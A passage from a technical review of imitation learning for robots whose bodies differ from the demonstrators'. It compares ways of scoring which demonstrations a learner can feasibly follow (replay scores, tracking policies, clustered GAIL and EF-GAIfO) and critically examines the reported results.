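They considered two simpler rules for $d_{\max}$. Using the largest distance among the demonstrations could give credit to a completely infeasible one, while using the largest distance among the random trajectories could exclude demonstrations that are nearly feasible. They instead replay the random trajectories again, adding a small shift to the learner's state at each step, and take the largest average distance.

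The user must still choose the maximum shift. Cao and Sadigh tuned it on one task in each environment, with values ranging from 0.0005 for a simulated swimmer to 0.1 for a robot arm. On one swimming task, they found that a wide range of values worked, but too large a value gave positive scores to infeasible demonstrations.

These thresholds allow for the model's errors on random movements, but the model may do much worse on the demonstrations. In the example above, it could replay slow random trajectories perfectly and still fail at 0.8 metres per step, and the thresholds would not reveal the problem. Better training data would help. Cao and Sadigh suggest first training a rough policy on all the demonstrations and using it to generate the learner's trajectories. They propose this to save time, but it should also give the model more practice on movements like those in the demonstrations.

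Another option is to score each step separately, as Takahashi and colleagues do. Each prediction starts from the demonstrated pose, so an error on one step doesn't affect the next. At 1.5 metres per step, every step would be half a metre too long, however many there were. But the learner may never reach the pose where a step begins. If a wall blocks its way, the steps on the far side can still get high scores. This method also still needs a good inverse model, and Takahashi and colleagues report that the performance of their policies depends heavily on the model's accuracy.

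Cao, Sadigh and colleagues later made the same criticism of the replay score and replaced the inverse model with a policy trained to track the demonstrations.

### Scoring quality as well

A learner can replay a demonstration well even if it is useless, such as a recording of a robot of the learner's own type moving aimlessly. Cao and Sadigh therefore give each demonstration a second score, for quality, based on its return $\eta$. Cao and Sadigh also assume that the reward depends only on transitions, so the same formula applies to all demonstrations, whatever body produced them.

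Comparing returns directly would be unfair to demonstrations that start far from the goal. Suppose a car loses one point for every step until it arrives. A perfect drive from two steps away has a return of −2, and a perfect drive from ten steps away has a return of −10. If training favoured the higher return, the learner would see little of how to drive the longer route. Cao and Sadigh therefore compare each demonstration with the best feasible one that starts nearby. For a demonstration $\xi$ that starts in $s_0$, the standard $b$ and the quality score $w_o$ are

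$$b(s_0) = \max\left\{\eta_{\xi'} : \lVert s'_0 - s_0 \rVert < \varepsilon,\ w_f(\xi') > 0\right\}, \qquad w_o(\xi) = \exp\left(-\frac{(\eta_\xi - b(s_0))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The maximum is over demonstrations $\xi'$ whose starting state $s'_0$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $s_0$. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls as the return gets worse. Both perfect drives now score 1. With $\sigma = 2$, a drive that takes 14 steps from the distant start scores about 0.14.

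The final score is the product $w = w_f \times w_o$, so a demonstration must score reasonably well on both factors to have much influence. Training samples transitions in proportion to this score.

The method needs the return of every demonstration, but not the reward function that produced it. A person could grade each recording by hand, but grading a thousand would be a lot of work.

The standard excludes demonstrations with a feasibility score of 0, because the learner can't be expected to match their returns. But it includes any demonstration with a score above 0, even one the learner can't follow. In the speed-limit example, suppose the return is the distance covered in metres and $\sigma = 2$. The demonstration at 1.5 metres per step covers 6 metres and sets the standard. Its quality score is 1, so its final score is 0.5. The demonstration at 0.8 metres per step covers 3.2 metres, so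 its quality and final scores are both about 0.38. Training then favours the faster demonstration, although the learner can follow only the slower one. If $d_{\max}$ were 1.25 or lower, the faster demonstration would be excluded and the slower one would score 1.

The quality score also doesn't prevent the learner from copying the demonstrators' limits, because the standard can't be higher than the best recording. If every demonstrator were limited to 0.8 metres per step, a demonstration at that speed would get full marks for feasibility and quality, even though the learner can move 1 metre per step.

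The quality score also depends on which other demonstrations start nearby. A feasible demonstration with no neighbours is compared only with itself and scores 1, however bad it is. When there are neighbours, the method assumes that the best possible returns from nearby starts are similar. Cao and Sadigh give the example of two nearby starts on opposite sides of an obstacle, which may need very different routes to the goal. A perfect drive from the worse side could then get a low score, leaving the learner with little data on how to reach the goal from that side.

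### What the experiments found

Cao and Sadigh tested the method on five tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations for each. Some demonstrations came from an optimal policy for the learner's own body, some from a poor, barely trained policy for the same body, and the rest from an optimal policy for a different body.

| Task | How the bodies differ | Own body, optimal | Own body, poor | Different body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
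| Reacher: turn a one-jointed arm to a target | Can turn only clockwise, or only anticlockwise | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Driving: steer around an obstacle to a goal | Slow car, or fast car | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Swimmer: move a three-link body forward | Back joint locked, or front joint locked | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Ant: walk forward on four legs | Legs swing near the direction of travel, or across it | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
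| Franka arm: lower an object past an obstacle to a table | Three working joints, or seven | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

On the first four tasks, each body served as the learner in turn. On the last task, the learner was the arm with three working joints, which Cao and Sadigh tested in simulation and on a real robot.

They compared their method with GAIL without any scores, with SAIL, which is designed for demonstrators with different dynamics, and with 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, which are designed for demonstrations of mixed quality. Their method had the highest average return in all ten tests, sometimes by a large margin. With the slow car, for example, it averaged −654, while 2IWIL, the next best, averaged −5,189.

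This comparison favours their method somewhat, because GAIL and SAIL don't use the returns of the demonstrations. It is more informative to remove one score at a time, as Cao and Sadigh did on three of the tasks. The average returns were:

| Test | No scores | Feasibility only | Quality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, back joint locked | 20 | 24 | 63 | 122 |
| Swimmer, front joint locked | 12 | 0 | 150 | 167 |
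| Ant, legs near the direction of travel | −48 | −42 | 689 | 1,979 |
| Ant, legs across it | 1,152 | 1,621 | 1,389 | 1,709 |
| Franka arm, simulated | −1,415 | −1,412 | −1,124 | −979 |
| Franka arm, real | −1,177 | −1,203 | −902 | −500 |

The feasibility score helped little on its own, except in one of the Ant tests. This is because even if the score removed every demonstration from the different body, it would leave 10 optimal demonstrations among 495 poor ones.

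Adding feasibility to quality raised the average in all six tests, which is the best evidence that the replay score is useful. But some of the gains are uncertain. For the Ant with its legs across the direction of travel, the gain was 320, smaller than the standard deviations of 356 with quality only and 412 with both. The other Ant gained much more, about 1,290, but its results with quality only also varied a lot.

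On Reacher and Driving, Cao and Sadigh couldn't remove feasibility without affecting the quality score, because the standard for quality depends on feasibility. They instead replaced the comparison among nearby starts with the raw return. The slow car's average fell from −654 to −4,812, so a fair comparison between starting points mattered a great deal on this task. Using only feasibility gave an average of −7,364, worse than the −6,218 from using no scores.

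How much the scores help depends on the mixture of demonstrations. Cao and Sadigh chose proportions that ordinary imitation couldn't easily handle. When they raised the share of optimal demonstrations for the swimmer far enough, GAIL learned the optimal policy without any scores. They also kept the optimal share at 1% and varied the ratio of poor demonstrations to those from the other body. As poor demonstrations became more common, using the feasibility score alone worked less well, but the full method did better than the alternatives at every ratio they tried.

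Cao and Sadigh say that none of the five environments involves force interactions, but they argue that the method would also work with such forces, as long as the learner can interact with the environment to generate trajectories. Takebayashi and colleagues, who work with a four-legged robot, are less optimistic about methods that need a dynamics model. An accurate model of a whole body is hard to build because moving one part affects the others, and the model also has to account for contact and balance. Random movement may be a poor source of training data for such a robot, since the robot would probably spend much of its time fallen over.

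## Scoring a demonstration by training the learner to track it

Cao and colleagues avoid the inverse dynamics model that the replay score requires. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy for the learner that follows the demonstrations as closely as possible, then score each demonstration by how closely the policy follows it. The learner needs an environment to train in, usually a simulator, but the method doesn't require knowing the dynamics.

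### The feasibility MDP

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward, starting states and a discount factor. Cao and colleagues keep the learner's own states, actions and dynamics, change the rest, and call the result a feasibility MDP (f-MDP).

The initial, one-step version places the learner in a demonstrated state $s^d_t$ and lets it take one action. The reward is the negative distance between the state the learner reaches and the next demonstrated state, $s^d_{t+1}$. If the best action brings the distance to zero, the transition is feasible.

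However, the learner may be unable to occupy $s^d_t$ at all. In their bookshelf example, the arm with three working joints can move only in one plane, while the arm with seven can leave that plane to go around the books. The smaller arm can't occupy most of the positions along that path, so the test can't start from them. In other cases, a simulator could put the learner in a state it could never reach by itself, such as on the far side of a wall, but a good result from there would be misleading.

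The trajectory version therefore starts the learner only in the first state of a demonstration. Cao and colleagues assume that all the agents share the same starting states, so the learner can always begin there. It then moves for as many steps as the demonstration lasts, and each step earns

$$R^f(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = -\lVert s_{t+1} - s^d_{t+1} \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the state the learner has reached through its own actions. A demonstration the learner can follow exactly gets a total score of 0, the maximum, and any other gets a negative total.

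The distance is Euclidean (straight-line), but others are possible. On a simulated swimmer, the sum of absolute differences between coordinates worked about as well. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two state vectors, did worse.

### From tracking reward to feasibility score

Once the policy has trained, it tracks each demonstration $\xi$, and the demonstration's feasibility score is

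$$w(\xi) = \exp\left(\frac{-\sum_{t=1}^{N} (\gamma^f)^t \lVert s_t - s^d_t \rVert - C}{\sigma}\right)$$

The sum adds the tracking errors over the $N$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma^f$ makes later errors count for less. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls as the errors grow, and $C$ shifts the whole scale.

We return to the learner that covers at most 1 metre per step, now with demonstrations of four steps. We assume that it tracks each one as well as its speed allows, and set $C = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$.

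| Demonstrated speed (metres per step) | Distance behind after each step (metres) | Score with $\gamma^f = 0.5$ | Score with no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.44 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.04 | 0.000000002 |

At 1.5 metres per step, the discounted errors are 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.13 to two decimal places. They add up to 0.81, so the score is $e^{-0.81} \approx 0.44$. Without the discount, the errors add up to 5 and the score is close to zero, like the score for the much faster demonstration. The discount is meant to prevent this. A learner that has strayed from a demonstration tends to stray further, so without the discount every long, infeasible demonstration gets a huge penalty, and the score no longer separates the nearly feasible ones from the hopeless ones.

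A larger $\sigma$ could also separate these two demonstrations. With no discount and $\sigma = 6.15$, they again score 0.44 and 0.04. But a larger $\sigma$ doesn't correct for differences in length. If the demonstration at 1.5 metres per step lasted eight steps instead of four, its score would fall from 0.44 to 0.38 with the discount, but to 0.05 with the larger $\sigma$.

The drawback of this discounting is that late failures hardly count. Cao and colleagues use $\gamma^f = 0.9$ in all their experiments, which gives the first 44 steps of a long demonstration about 99% of the weight. This probably does little harm in swimming or walking, where the same movements recur from the start. It is riskier for a task like shelving a book, where the hard part may come near the end. Cao and colleagues recommend a higher $\gamma^f$ for bodies that move only a little at each step, because errors then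 build up more slowly.

$C$ is usually set to the highest total reward for any demonstration, so that the best-tracked one scores exactly 1. In the table, $C = 0$ because a feasible demonstration had a total reward of 0. Without that demonstration, $C$ would be −0.81, and the demonstration at 1.5 metres per step would score 1 even though the learner cannot keep up with it. The shift is useful because a trained policy makes small errors even on feasible demonstrations. But a score of 1 marks only the best demonstration available, which the learner may be unable to follow.

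All the transitions in a demonstration share its score. Cao and colleagues considered scoring each step by its own tracking error, but this would penalize later steps for errors carried over from earlier ones. The final policy trains on transitions sampled in proportion to their scores, as it does with the replay score.

Their experiments all use deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, they propose using the expected distance instead. That would penalise even a demonstrator with the same body as the learner, because the learner can't reproduce random events in the demonstration, such as a gust of wind.

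### How well the score worked

Four of the tasks use standard simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and each task has four demonstrators.

| Task | What varies | Learner | Two closer demonstrators | Two more distant demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer: three links | Limits of the front and back joints | 100° and 10° | 100° and 12°; 100° and 20° | 100° and 100°; 10° and 100° |
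| Walker2d: two legs | Friction of the feet | 24.9 | 19.9; 9.9 | 0.9; 0.7 |
| HalfCheetah: front and back leg | Strength of the front and back legs, relative to normal | 0.01 and 1 | 0.05 and 1; 0.5 and 1 | 1 and 0.5; 1 and 0.05 |
| Hopper: one leg | Gravity | 15 | 20; 9.81 | 5; 2 |

Each closer demonstrator supplied 50 recordings (25 for HalfCheetah), and each distant one supplied 500. Cao and colleagues chose the mixtures so that a learner imitating everything would not find the best policy. The average returns were:

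| Task | State-only GAIL, no scores | SAIL | Replay score | Tracking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 31 | −3 | 48 | 74 |
| Walker2d | 261 | 19 | 227 | 3,144 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,444 | −603 | 2,594 | 2,831 |
| Hopper | 3,010 | −7 | 1,916 | 3,330 |

SAIL did worse than plain GAIL throughout. Cao and colleagues think this is because SAIL follows the demonstrated states more strictly, including those of the distant demonstrators.

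The tracking score had the highest average on every task, but its gain over the replay score was statistically significant in only three of the six MuJoCo tests. In the first four tests, the gain was significant on Walker2d and Hopper but not on Swimmer ($p = 0.116$) or HalfCheetah ($p = 0.188$). Here $p$ is the chance of a gap at least that large if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. With only five training runs per method, the tests could easily have missed a real difference. Cao and colleagues also ran a second version of two tasks, with other bodies and mixtures, and the gain was significant on HalfCheetah ($p = 0.0037$) but not on Walker2d ($p = 0.297$).

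The book-shelving task used a Franka arm, both simulated and real. The learner could use three joints, and it had 5 recordings from an arm with the same three joints and 43 from the arm with seven. The return subtracted 1 point per step and 10,000 for any collision, and added 5,000 for placing the book in the empty space. The tracking score beat the other methods on both return and success rate, with $p$ far below 0.001 against the replay score.

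On all four MuJoCo tasks, adding recordings from the distant demonstrators lowered the return of every method, including this one. The score reduces the harm from unsuitable recordings but doesn't remove it. The total amount of data mattered much less. Using a fifth of the recordings, in the same proportions, lowered the return from 3,144 to 3,138 on Walker2d and from 74 to 68 on Swimmer.

Training a second policy to score the demonstrations took about $5 \times 10^5$ steps of practice on the MuJoCo tasks, less than 1% of the $7 \times 10^7$ used for the imitation that followed. Tracking is easier to learn because the policy only ever starts from the recorded starting states. Cao and colleagues train a separate tracking policy for each demonstrator, so if the figure is for a single policy, four of them would take about 3% as many steps as imitation. On the arm, scoring took 5,120 steps, a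 fifth of the 25,600 used for imitation, though they call this negligible too.

### Demonstrators with different styles

Cao and colleagues' tracking policy chooses its action from the learner's current state alone, with no input identifying which demonstration it should track. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations* that this makes the score unreliable when demonstrators have several distinct styles.

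Suppose all the recordings start at the same spot in front of an obstacle. Sixty per cent pass 1 metre to the left of its centre, and the rest pass 1 metre to the right. The policy has to follow one course for all of them. Always going left gives the smallest average distance from the recordings, but it leaves the policy 2 metres from every right-hand recording at the obstacle. Those recordings get low scores even if the learner could follow them perfectly. The problem is worse when the learner can't do what the majority did, because training then brings the policy as close as it can get to movements the learner can't make, and the useful minority of recordings gets low scores. In most of the MuJoCo tests above, the recordings from distant demonstrators outnumbered the others by at least ten to one.

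Training one policy per demonstrator reduces the problem if the engineer knows who made each recording and each demonstrator sticks to one style. Qiu and colleagues instead assume an unknown mixture. They also object that tracking is slow to learn, since the policy can't improve at a late step until it can track the earlier ones.

Their remedy starts by sorting the recordings into clusters of similar behaviour. Comparing recordings step by step doesn't work well when their lengths differ, so they train a neural network to do the comparing. From each of $N$ recordings they cut two random snippets of equal length (15 or 20 steps), and the network turns each snippet into a list of numbers called its features. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the features of the two snippets from recording $i$, the network trains to minimise

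$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\langle u_i, v_i\rangle}}{e^{\langle u_i, v_i\rangle} + \sum_{z} e^{\langle u_i, z\rangle}}$$

The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, and $z$ runs over the features of snippets from the other recordings. The loss is small when snippets from the same recording have similar features and snippets from different recordings don't. Training with this kind of loss is called contrastive learning.

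On its own, the loss would also push apart two recordings in the same style. Qiu and colleagues therefore add a clustering term. They assign every snippet to the nearest of $K$ cluster centres and add $\lambda/2$ times its squared distance from that centre to the loss. The centres move as the features change. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.003 to 0.1 worked well, while values above 1 drew all the snippets into one or two clusters. With too few clusters, returns were lower and varied more. Extra clusters did no harm beyond requiring more computation.

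Next they train a separate state-only GAIL for each cluster, with its own policy and discriminator $D_k$. The labels are 0 for demonstrated transitions and 1 for the learner's, so a high output means that a transition looks like something the learner does. What they call the transferability of a demonstrated transition is the output of its own cluster's discriminator:

$$w(s^d_t, s^d_{t+1}) = D_k(s^d_t, s^d_{t+1})$$

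They read an output close to 1 as a sign that the learner can achieve the transition. But an ideal discriminator outputs only one half even for a transition that the learner makes exactly as often as the demonstrators. This doesn't affect training, which only uses the weights relative to each other. A more important problem is that the output depends on what the cluster's policy has learned to do. A feasible but hard transition gets a low weight if the policy hasn't mastered it. The tracking score has the same weakness.

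Qiu and colleagues tested the method on three MuJoCo bodies, a car steering past two obstacles, and a simulated arm pushing a box across a desk. It had the highest final return on all five. For Hopper, they also varied how many recordings came from the two distant demonstrators for each one from the two closer ones:

| Distant recordings per closer one | No scores | Replay score | Tracking score | Clusters and transferability |
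|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,926 | 1,547 | 2,947 | 3,259 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 836 | 2,791 | 3,049 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 908 | 1,040 | 3,113 |
| 50 | 739 | 764 | 1,276 | 2,890 |

The new method's performance dropped little even when 98% of the recordings came from distant demonstrators. It dropped more on Walker2d, where the method's return fell from 2,077 to 1,629 as the share of distant recordings grew. But most of the other methods had returns near 300 there even at the smallest share, and all of them did at the largest.

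They also tried a stronger version of the replay score, training its inverse model on movements from a rough imitation policy instead of random movements. Cao and Sadigh had suggested something similar. On Hopper, the stronger version raised the return from 1,547 to 2,287 with the even mixture, but it made no real difference with 50 distant recordings for each closer one.

Scoring demonstrations badly can be worse than not scoring them at all. On HalfCheetah, the tracking score gave average returns between 247 and 1,613 over four mixtures, while GAIL without any scores stayed above 2,200. On Walker2d, with 25 recordings from one demonstrator and 50 from each of the others, the tracking score's result was 283, far below the 3,144 in the earlier paper. Zhangjie Cao co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the older method probably doesn't explain the drop. The bodies and mixtures had changed,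 and pooling the recordings may have left the tracking score without the separate policies it was designed to use. Whatever the cause, the score seems less dependable than the first experiments suggested.

On the driving task, Qiu and colleagues also found that removing clustering from their method lowered the return, and removing transferability as well lowered it further. Replacing the contrastive step with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, applied directly to snippets of the recordings, also lowered the return. The main drawback of the method is that every cluster needs its own GAIL, which Qiu and colleagues say could become impractical with hundreds or thousands of clusters.

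### Tracking with the target as an input

A policy can also handle many styles if its input includes the motion to be tracked. The same policy can then go left for one recording and right for another. Work on humanoid robots uses this approach with large collections of human motion capture, retargeted to the robot's joints.

In *ExBody2*, Ji, Peng and colleagues (2024) first trained a policy on all their motions, feasible or not. They then ranked the motions by how badly the policy tracked them. They counted only lower-body errors, because the legs matter most for balance, so a motion with wild arms but steady legs could stay in the data. To find the cut-off, they trained new policies on subsets with different maximum errors. A moderate limit consistently worked best, because a strict one left only motions too simple to prepare the robot for the rest, and a loose one let in too many that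 the robot couldn't do.

*Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation* (2024) describes a similar filter. Its tracking policy uses information available only in simulation and trains without the random physics changes that help a policy cope with the real world. The policy should therefore track motions about as well as possible, so the filter treats any motion the policy fails to track as implausible for the robot. About 8,500 of 10,000 motions passed.

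A policy can fail to track a motion because it needed more training, and it can track a useless motion well. *EGM* (2025) gives some reason for caution about large filtered collections. It compares a policy trained on 674 motions that people screened by hand with one trained on 10,393 motions left after filtering out those that a tracking policy followed with very high error. The policy trained on the smaller set was more accurate and generalised better. The sets differed in more than feasibility, so the comparison can't show that the filter let through motions the robot couldn't perform.

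Scoring motions without a tracking policy takes less compute. In *LIMMT*, Guan, Qi and colleagues (2026) replay each retargeted motion in a simulator and deduct points for physical faults, such as floating, sinking into the floor or exceeding the joints' speed limits. Using only the motions that passed raised one system's success rate from 94.2% to 95.4% and another's from 82.5% to 84.3%. These gains are small compared with those on Walker2d, perhaps because most of the motions in this collection were already usable.

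### Feasible but poor demonstrations

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method only filters out demonstrations that are far from feasible. It doesn't help when demonstrations are feasible but poor, which they say happens especially when the demonstrator is more restricted than the learner. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that the demonstrations are optimal for the learner. In their HalfCheetah test, the learner had full strength in both legs while every demonstrator had one weakened leg, so the learner may have been capable of more than any recording contained. They compared their method only with other ways of imitating the same recordings, so the comparison couldn't reveal whether the learner had copied the demonstrators' limits.

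The tracking reward even discourages the learner from using abilities that the demonstrator lacked. If the speed-limited learner moved at full speed while tracking the demonstration that covers 0.8 metres per step, it would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and then 0.8 metres ahead over the four steps. The f-MDP penalises being ahead as much as being behind.

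## Scoring demonstrations from the learner's own experience

The scores described so far all require extra work before imitation can start, such as training a dynamics model or a tracking policy. But a learner that practises during imitation produces evidence about its abilities without this extra work, since it can make every transition it has made before. Takebayashi and colleagues use this evidence in EF-GAIfO (experience-based feasibility-aware GAIfO), which scores the demonstrations while the policy trains.

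### How EF-GAIfO works

EF-GAIfO adds an autoencoder to GAIfO, the state-only form of adversarial imitation. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. A few numbers can't hold everything, so the network gets good at rebuilding inputs like its training data and usually does worse on others. EF-GAIfO trains the autoencoder on the learner's own transitions.

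In each round of training, the policy acts and improves, and the autoencoder trains on the resulting transitions. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild a sample of demonstrated transitions. For each coordinate of the state, EF-GAIfO takes the larger of the squared errors in the two states, and it averages these over the coordinates to get the error $e$. The weight of the transition is 1 if $e$ is below a threshold $\tau_{\text{low}}$, 0 if it is above $\tau_{\text{high}}$, and otherwise

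$$w = \frac{\tau_{\text{high}} - e}{\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}}}$$

Suppose a demonstrated step goes from (2, 0) to (2.5, 0), and the autoencoder reconstructs the first point exactly but puts the second at (2.3, 0.1). The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, so $e = 0.025$. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.04, the weight is 0.5.

The weight then enters the discriminator's training. EF-GAIfO keeps GAIfO's objective but multiplies $\log D$ by $w$ for each demonstrated transition. With $\mu^E$ and $\mu^\pi$ now standing for how often the demonstrator and the learner make a transition, an ideal discriminator gives the learner the reward

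$$-\log(1 - D) = \log\left(1 + w\,\frac{\mu^E}{\mu^\pi}\right)$$

When the two frequencies are equal, a transition with full weight earns 0.69, as in plain GAIfO, while one with a weight of 0.1 earns about 0.1.

EF-GAIfO sets the thresholds from a percentile of the demonstrations' own errors and gradually raises that percentile, though Takebayashi and colleagues don't give the schedule. If the thresholds in the example rose to 0.02 and 0.07, the same step's weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 even if the learner hadn't changed. Percentiles also make the score relative, so the most familiar-looking demonstrations could get some weight even if none were feasible.

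### Scoring single steps during training

Unlike the replay and tracking scores, EF-GAIfO scores each transition separately, so the learner can still learn from the parts of a recording before and after an impossible leap. It should also be less likely than the per-step score of Takahashi and colleagues to accept steps on the far side of a wall, because a learner that has never been behind the wall has no experience of those steps.

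Looking at two states at a time can also miss movements the robot can't make. If the state doesn't include velocity, a fast step to the right and a fast step to the left may both be familiar, even though the robot can't do one straight after the other.

A score fixed before training gives the policy an objective that doesn't change, and an engineer can inspect the score before imitation begins. EF-GAIfO doesn't need a separate exploration phase, but its objective changes during training, partly in response to the policy itself. The policy's experience sets the weights that shape the reward, and the reward determines what the policy experiences next.

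### Results

Takebayashi and colleagues compared EF-GAIfO with plain GAIfO and with WGAIfO, their state-only adaptation of a weighting method for imperfect demonstrations. They used the two moving-point tests described earlier, in which the point can follow only some of the demonstrated speeds or paths. They tested twenty policies per method, with ten attempts for each policy.

The experiments also used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with a gripper. It was trained to walk to an object and pick it up using 30 human recordings, which deliberately included fast reaches and steep body tilts. The test settings were three fixed object positions and one random position. Five policies per method made 100 attempts in each simulated setting, and the real robot made ten attempts per setting.

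| Test | EF-GAIfO | WGAIfO | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, mixed speeds | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Point, mixed paths | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Four-legged robot, simulated | 84–88% | 26–39% | 35–42% |
| Four-legged robot, real | 70–80% | 10–30% | 10–20% |

The gaps are too large to be due to chance. On the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts overall, while each of the other methods succeeded in 6. WGAIfO often tilted the body so far that the gripper hit the ground and couldn't close, and GAIfO tended to miss the object.

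WGAIfO may be a stronger rival than the table suggests. Its results in simulation varied so much that some of its five policies must have worked well while others almost always failed. The real-robot trials seem to use one policy per method, so another of its policies might have done much better. For WGAIfO's result with mixed speeds, the paper gives a standard deviation of 44.7 points, which is impossible for twenty success rates that average 20%. One success in five runs would give that figure, so this result may come from fewer runs than the others.

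### How the weights changed

In the point tests, the speed limit determines which demonstrations are feasible, so it is possible to check the weights. The average weights after 100 and 3,000 rounds of training were:

| Test | Demonstrations | EF-GAIfO, 100 | EF-GAIfO, 3,000 | WGAIfO, 100 | WGAIfO, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed speeds | Feasible | 0.142 | 0.924 | 0.450 | 0.402 |
| Mixed speeds | Infeasible | 0.016 | 0.141 | 0.023 | 0.0001 |
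| Mixed paths | Feasible | 0.152 | 0.721 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Mixed paths | Infeasible | 0.0035 | 0.0707 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

As the learner gains experience, the difference between the weights of feasible and infeasible demonstrations grows, from 0.13 to 0.78 with mixed speeds, which supports Takebayashi and colleagues' conclusion that the estimates discriminate better. But the ratio of the feasible weight to the infeasible weight falls, from about nine to under seven with mixed speeds and from 43 to 10 with mixed paths.

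The looser thresholds could explain this rise, since they raise the weight of any transition whose error stays the same. The autoencoder may also have become better at reconstructing fast steps as the learner tried a wider range of speeds. Running EF-GAIfO with fixed thresholds would help separate the two explanations, but nobody did this.

WGAIfO ended up excluding the infeasible demonstrations almost completely, more thoroughly than EF-GAIfO did, yet it succeeded only 20% of the time. With mixed speeds, the weight it gave feasible demonstrations varied enormously between runs, so in many of them it had probably discarded nearly everything. That doesn't explain the result with mixed paths, where this weight was always close to 0.3. Perhaps 0.3 was an average of full weight on part of each route and almost none on the rest. Whatever the explanation, EF-GAIfO's success can't be due only to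 removing infeasible data, and keeping enough of the feasible data may matter just as much.

### Feasible but unfamiliar

EF-GAIfO treats demonstrations as feasible if they resemble what the learner has already done, but a learner may be capable of motions it has never tried. Such a motion gets a low weight and earns little reward, so the policy has little incentive to try it, and it stays unfamiliar. A robot that starts out walking slowly could end up ignoring fast demonstrations because of its early habits, even though its legs could manage them.

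The tests with the point hardly measure this problem. The speed test used demonstrations at only two speeds, so the slower ones were always right to copy. A harder test would add demonstrations just below the point's speed limit. In the path test, the point needed only one of its two feasible paths to reach the goal, so a perfect success rate doesn't show that it learned both.

Loosening the thresholds helps because it gives weight to demonstrations slightly outside the learner's experience, and the reward then draws the policy toward them. If the policy succeeds, those motions become familiar, and motions slightly beyond them become less unfamiliar. However, a high error can mean either that the learner hasn't tried a motion or that the motion is impossible. In the first test, for example, the point's speed limit along the route was 3.9 metres per second. A step at 4 metres per second on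 a well-practised stretch would be impossible, but its error would be low because it is so close to what the point has already done. The error would be higher for an easy step at 2 metres per second in a part of the plane the point has never visited. Any threshold loose enough to admit the easy step could also admit the impossible one.

The right percentile also depends on what share of the recordings is feasible. About half were feasible in the point tests, but only 2% were in the hardest mixtures that Qiu and colleagues tried. With so few feasible recordings, a percentile that suited the point tests could let in many infeasible ones.

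The results on the four-legged robot are ambiguous for the same reason. Steeply tilted transitions lost weight during training, even as the thresholds loosened, and Takebayashi and colleagues interpret this as EF-GAIfO suppressing motions the robot has difficulty reproducing. But the policy could have stopped tilting steeply for some other reason. The autoencoder, which kept training on newer transitions, could then have become worse at reconstructing the earlier, steeper ones, lowering their weights. No separate measurement shows how far the robot could tilt. The policy also worked through an existing walking controller, so the controller, rather than the legs, may have prevented some tilts.

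*X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar assumption, although it trains its classifier before the policy. The classifier learns to tell human actions from robot actions, and human actions that it mistakes for robot actions count as feasible. With 100 human demonstrations and only five robot demonstrations per task, the classifier may label a grasp that the robot could perform as human simply because none of the five robot demonstrations includes it.

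### Motions that only looked impossible

A learner's experience can be misleading about which demonstrations it is able to follow. In *BeyondMimic* (2025), a simulated humanoid trained on three long motion recordings couldn't finish any of them after 30,000 rounds, stalling at a cartwheel, a jumping spin and a balance. When training concentrated on the difficult parts, it completed all three within 10,000 rounds. A score based on the first policy's experience could easily have marked the cartwheel as infeasible.

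In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated 80-kilogram humanoid kept failing some motions even when it trained only on the ones it had failed. The standard reward penalised effort and abrupt changes in the commands. Removing those penalties, with the same number of training rounds, raised success from 96.4% to 98.8% on fast motions and from 90.6% to 93.6% on balancing motions. The commands became too jerky for a real robot, but smoothing the policy in a different way restored near-normal smoothness and kept success on fast motions at 98.4%.

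For some balancing motions, the robot fell before it could learn anything useful. Jiang and colleagues started training on these motions with weaker gravity and gradually restored it, which raised success on balancing motions to 93.0%. These gains are only a few percentage points, but they include motions that the robot was physically able to do but had not learned in its original training. Other failures remain hard to explain, and Jiang and colleagues say some may come from faulty recordings or real physical limits.

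### Using progress to tell hard from impossible

A learner can get better at a hard motion with practice, but not at an impossible one beyond a certain point. Pan and Zhao (2026), in *ComplexMimic*, use this difference to decide what a simulated humanoid should practise in cluttered rooms. They regularly test the policy on each recorded motion and keep two running averages. $D$ is how often it fails, and $I$ is how much its return has improved since the previous test. Their score for choosing motions within a group simplifies to

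$$s = D - \lambda \max(0,\ \epsilon - I)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the expected improvement, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for falling short of it. Suppose the policy always fails two motions, so $D = 1$ for both, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 10$. If its return improves by 0.1 per test on the first motion and not at all on the second, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. The policy practises motions with higher scores more often.

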